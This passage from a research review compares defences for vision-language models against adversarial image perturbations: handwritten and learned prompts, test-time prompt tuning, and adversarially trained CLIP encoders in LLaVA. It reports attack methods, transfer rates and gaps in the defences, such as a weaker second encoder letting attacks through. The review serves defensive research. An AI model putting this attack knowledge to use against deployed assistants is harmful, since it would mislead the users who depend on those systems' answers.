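A perturbed image can affect a model's answers differently depending on the question. Bai and colleagues' perturbations produce "unknown" for private questions and leave most other answers unchanged, but those two groups of questions differ far more than a question about a goat and one about a sheep. TokRA comes closer to what the attacker needs, since it often made Qwen3-VL confirm the wrong object and deny the right one.

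### Without the model's weights

CroPA needs full access to the model it attacks. Luo and colleagues' pictures almost never produced the target text on a model with a very different design. Even between the similar models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, CroPA succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time. Each picture also needs its own perturbation, and making 50 took Mittal and colleagues more than six hours on a large graphics card.

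Untargeted attacks transfer to other models somewhat better. Mittal and colleagues found that CroPA pictures made on BLIP-2 caused errors in 51% of cases on InstructBLIP, 30% on LLaVA and 14% on OpenFlamingo. Pictures made on OpenFlamingo caused errors in at most 4% of cases on the other three. Bai and colleagues measured less transfer to LLaVA, where none of the six methods they compared changed more than 14% of the answers to private questions.

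CroPA itself therefore poses little threat to closed models. Images made using public image encoders, such as those that fooled GPT-5.4, are a greater threat. Random prompts do not defend against them because these images were never fitted to a user's wording.

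## How do prompt changes compare with training against attacks?

Two alternatives to rewording a prompt by hand are to optimise it on attacked images and to train the image encoder so that small pixel changes affect its features less. Training the encoder this way has made LLaVA much harder to fool, even for an attacker with full access to the model, but less accurate on clean images.

### Learning a prompt from attacked images

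Research on learned prompts mostly uses CLIP as a classifier. CLIP's text encoder converts a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a sheep", into a vector, and its image encoder does the same for the picture. The classifier chooses the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Changing the phrases changes the class vectors, which may increase the margin by which the right class scores above the others. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, so these results do not carry over directly to assistants.

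Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, first compared six phrases, four written by hand and two containing random letters or digits, on 11 datasets. Attacks were strongest, or within 0.06 percentage points of the strongest, when the attacker used the same phrase as the classifier. When the attacker used a different phrase, accuracy rose by at most 3.3 points, perhaps because every phrase still contained the name of the class. When the attacker knew the phrase, accuracy ranged from 8.5% with random letters in front of the class name to 10.6% with "this is a photo of a".

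They then replaced the handwritten words with adjustable vectors, a method they call Adversarial Prompt Tuning. (Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave the same name to a method of their own in 2023.) With v for the vectors, training solves

min over v of the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ, v), y)], subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

Both encoders stay fixed while training repeats two steps:

1. Attack a batch of labelled pictures with three steps of PGD, using the current v.
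2. Adjust v to lower the loss on those attacked pictures.

Training was much less effective when the attacks always used "a photo of a" instead of the current v. The attacker also used the defender's learned prompt in the tests, running 100 steps of PGD. The table gives average accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for different numbers of training pictures per class.

| Method | 1 picture, clean | 1 picture, attacked | 16 pictures, clean | 16 pictures, attacked | Full set, clean | Full set, attacked |
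|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 33.0% | 10.3% | 33.0% | 10.3% | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| One learned prompt for all classes | 33.1% | 11.4% | 51.1% | 20.2% | 54.9% | 24.8% |
| A learned prompt for each class | 28.1% | 8.1% | 54.2% | 20.7% | 59.4% | 27.0% |
| New final layer, no prompt | 19.2% | 8.5% | 51.5% | 22.9% | 54.9% | 27.5% |

(For ImageNet, the "full set" was 100 pictures per class.)

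Learned prompts kept a clear advantage when the attacker knew them, unlike handwritten warnings on VQA V2. But about half of the largest gain reflects better classification in general. The handwritten prompt kept 31% of its clean accuracy under attack. At that rate, the learned prompts, with 59.4% clean accuracy, would have scored 18.5% under attack. They scored 27.0%.

A separate comparison supports the view that training on attacked pictures itself improves robustness. With 16 pictures per class, prompts trained on attacked pictures were 3.5 to 16.8 points more accurate under attack than prompts trained on clean ones, depending on the dataset, but 1.3 to 7.9 points less accurate on clean pictures.

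The bottom row of the table suggests that the benefit comes from the labelled examples and has little to do with language. A new final layer, trained on attacked pictures without any prompt, was about as robust as the learned prompts once it had enough data. The learned vectors also make little sense as text, so nobody would have found them by writing better instructions. When Li and colleagues looked up the nearest real words, they found "wannabe" for a set of flower pictures and "instyle" for a set of pet pictures.

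Much of the benefit disappears when the task changes. A prompt learned on ImageNet raised average accuracy under attack on the other ten datasets only from 10.4% to 12.1%. More importantly, all these tests used an encoder already trained against attacks with another method, TeCoA. With an ordinary encoder, learned prompts could not effectively improve robustness.

### Adapting the prompt to each picture

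Test-time prompt tuning needs no labelled examples because it adjusts the prompt separately for each picture. The original method, TPT (2022), makes many cropped and flipped copies of the picture, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and averages their predictions. It then changes the prompt to make this average more confident. If the average favours "sheep", the update usually strengthens that prediction, whether or not it is right.

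*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) notes that several early methods of this type did not account for attacked pictures. R-TPT (2025) was designed for them. According to *SS-TPT* (2026), it separately makes the prediction for each copy more confident and gives more weight to reliable copies when combining the predictions. In tests reported in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 0.6% to 60.0%.

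Most of the gain in such figures comes from using multiple versions of each picture rather than from tuning prompts. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, tested a newer method, RITA, on eight classification datasets. RITA compares 64 versions of each picture with four adjustable prompts per class, and stores features from confident predictions to help classify later pictures. The researchers also averaged the predictions across versions without tuning any prompt.

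| Method | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 53.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| TPT | 61.7% | 39.3% | 21.9% |
| R-TPT | 61.1% | 50.5% | 33.1% |
| Averaging, no tuning | 61.1% | 51.6% | 33.8% |
| RITA | 62.0% | 52.7% | 35.0% |

At a budget of 1/255, averaging alone raised accuracy by 49.8 points, and RITA raised it by 50.9. The attacker had made each perturbation for the original picture on undefended CLIP, and cropping or flipping the picture disrupts the perturbation.

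Zhu and colleagues also tried an attack that took the cropping and flipping into account. RITA scored 53.4%, slightly higher than under the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows more should do at least as much damage, so the adapted attack was probably weak. RITA scored even higher, 55.4%, under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of attacks, and 50.5% under a single-step attack. These results do not show how well RITA would withstand a strong attack on the whole procedure, including the prompt update.

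Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to attacked pictures can also protect an assistant. It raised an ordinary LLaVA model's scores from near zero to levels comparable with those of models with hardened encoders. The noise moved the damaged features back towards those of the clean picture, raising the average cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. The protection lasted when the attacker averaged over random noise, but the researchers say it does not extend to fully adaptive attackers with white-box access.

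### Training the encoder

Adversarial training uses the same min–max formula as learned prompts, but adjusts the network's weights instead of a few prompt vectors. Each round alters the training images to cause errors, then changes the weights to reduce those errors. With three steps of PGD, a round takes about four gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

A common shortcut is to fine-tune only CLIP's image encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP do this while keeping the new features close to CLIP's original ones, so that developers can put the hardened encoder into an existing assistant. But keeping the features close limits how much the encoder can change. Malik and colleagues instead used AdvXLCLIP, a family of encoders already trained to resist attacks, using a very large collection of images and captions from the web. They then trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language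 model to work with the new encoder.

The table shows averages for two captioning datasets, scored with CIDEr, and four question-answering datasets. The attacker had full access to each model and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and used the strengthened version of APGD, which attacks pictures again if earlier attempts failed.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
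|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0.00% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the assistant | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44% | 30.19% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 percentage points on questions. It was also more accurate on clean pictures. Another encoder that was also free to depart from CLIP's original features, but was trained against attacks only on ImageNet, did worse than FARE on both tasks, so that freedom alone does not explain AdvXLCLIP-L's lead. The ImageNet encoder was smaller than the others, but its results fit the researchers' view that the lead comes from large-scale training on pictures with captions.

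Even the best protection, adversarial training of the whole assistant, only raised accuracy under attack on VQA V2 to 42.78%, from zero with ordinary CLIP. This is slightly below the 44.26% scored by the 2016 network that never saw the pictures. The hardened model may still use some visual information, since an attacker who knows the question can push a model's accuracy below what guessing would achieve.

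The same training failed when LLaVA kept its ordinary encoder. On clean pictures, its average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both were zero under the strongest attack. Adversarial training changes how the language model interprets visual features far more thoroughly than a prompt can, so if it could not make up for a fragile encoder, a few added sentences are unlikely to.

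Hardened encoders also resist images that attackers prepare on ordinary CLIP. In a separate test of fully fine-tuned LLaVA models, such images with a budget of 8/255 lowered the COCO caption score by less than 4 points with FARE, while the score with ordinary CLIP fell to 1.95. A developer who used a hardened encoder might therefore stop many of the transfer attacks that fool current assistants. Attackers could respond by preparing images on hardened public encoders, and Malik and colleagues found that images transfer well between closely related ones.

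Training against attacks can do harm that average scores don't show. FARE was much worse than ordinary CLIP at reading text in pictures. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA was 31.0%, compared with 42.86% for ordinary CLIP and 38.98% for AdvXLCLIP-L. Training against attacks can also make a model more sensitive to bad weather. As simulated fog went from the mildest to the most severe level, the caption score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP and by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. For loss of contrast, the falls were 31% and 95%. A developer of a driving system might find such large falls unacceptable.

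### Costs and access

These approaches protect different models against different attacks, so their scores do not form a single ranking. The practical differences are clearer.

| Approach | What the defender needs | Training | Extra work per picture | Clean accuracy | Evidence against an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | Control of the prompt | None | A few more tokens | From almost no change to a large loss | Small gain on captions, none on VQA V2 |
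| Learned prompt | Model weights, labelled pictures, a hardened encoder | Only the prompt vectors | Almost none | Higher with enough examples | Clear gains, for CLIP classifiers only |
| Prompt adapted to each picture | Model weights | None in advance | Dozens of copies and a prompt update | Usually higher | Large gain, but a weak test |
| Hardened encoder, otherwise like CLIP | Ability to replace the encoder | Fine-tuning the encoder | None | Moderate loss | Clear gain, in a strong test on LLaVA |
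| Hardened encoder with retrained assistant | All the weights and training data | Large-scale encoder training, then the assistant | None | Small loss on average | Larger gain, in the same test |

Of these approaches, a customer of a closed assistant can use only the first, because the others require access to the model's weights. The customer can also crop the picture or add noise before uploading it.

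Learned prompts are very small. A single learned word for CLIP has 512 numbers, and the 16-vector prompt shared by all classes has 8,192. Training them still requires computing gradients through the encoders for every attack step, but they take up little storage and add almost no computation to each prediction.

Adapting the prompt to every picture moves the extra computation from training to the time of use. RITA took 1.76 seconds per picture and R-TPT took 1.70. *SS-TPT* reports strong robustness with fewer copies of each picture, which should reduce this time. A hardened encoder the same size as the old one adds no delay. Training it takes a lot of computation, but the encoders that Malik and colleagues used are public, so a developer can skip the most demanding stage.

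### Do the gains add up?

Adding a handwritten prompt to a hardened model appears to help somewhat. Malik and colleagues tested prompts from Bhagwatkar and colleagues (warnings, a random sentence and a random string) under the stronger APGD attack. The gains were marginal on ordinary LLaVA and larger on the hardened models.

The attacker may not have known the new prompts in this test, and the researchers acknowledge that one who did might get around them. If the attacker used the original prompt, part of the gain on the hardened models may come from the mismatch between that prompt and the new ones. The result for ordinary LLaVA would then be even stronger evidence against prompt changes, because a stronger attack made for one wording would have worked almost as well under others.

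Step-by-step reasoning combines better with a hardened encoder, at least against pictures made for other models. In the experiments by McDonald and colleagues on Attack-Bard, reasoning alone raised LLaVA's accuracy by 6.5 points, and the hardened encoder in Delta2-LLaVA raised it by 24. Together they raised it by 35 points, 4.5 more than the sum. With FARE, the combined gain was 27.5 points, 3 more than the sum. The extra gains amount to nine and six of the 200 pictures, so they may be due to chance. But a hardened encoder leaves more pictures readable, which gives the reasoning more information to use.

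Adding RITA to FARE, a hardened encoder, raised average accuracy under attack from 23.3% to 41.0%, and averaging without prompt tuning reached 39.9%. RITA scored between 46.4% and 52.7% with three ordinary CLIP encoders at a budget of 1/255. If the FARE test used the same budget, RITA worked worse with the hardened encoder than with the ordinary ones. This is probably because cropping had already disrupted most of the attacks, which were not adapted to the defence, so the hardened encoder's lower clean accuracy mattered more than its robustness. An attack designed against the whole system could make the hardened encoder the better choice.

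Using an ordinary encoder alongside a hardened one can remove the protection. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both ordinary CLIP and AdvXL-G, another hardened encoder, hoping to combine their strengths. The pair matched ordinary CLIP on clean COCO pictures. Under attack with a budget of 8/255, however, its caption score fell to 10.88, compared with 75.58 for AdvXL-G alone, because the attacker could still mislead the language model through the weaker encoder.
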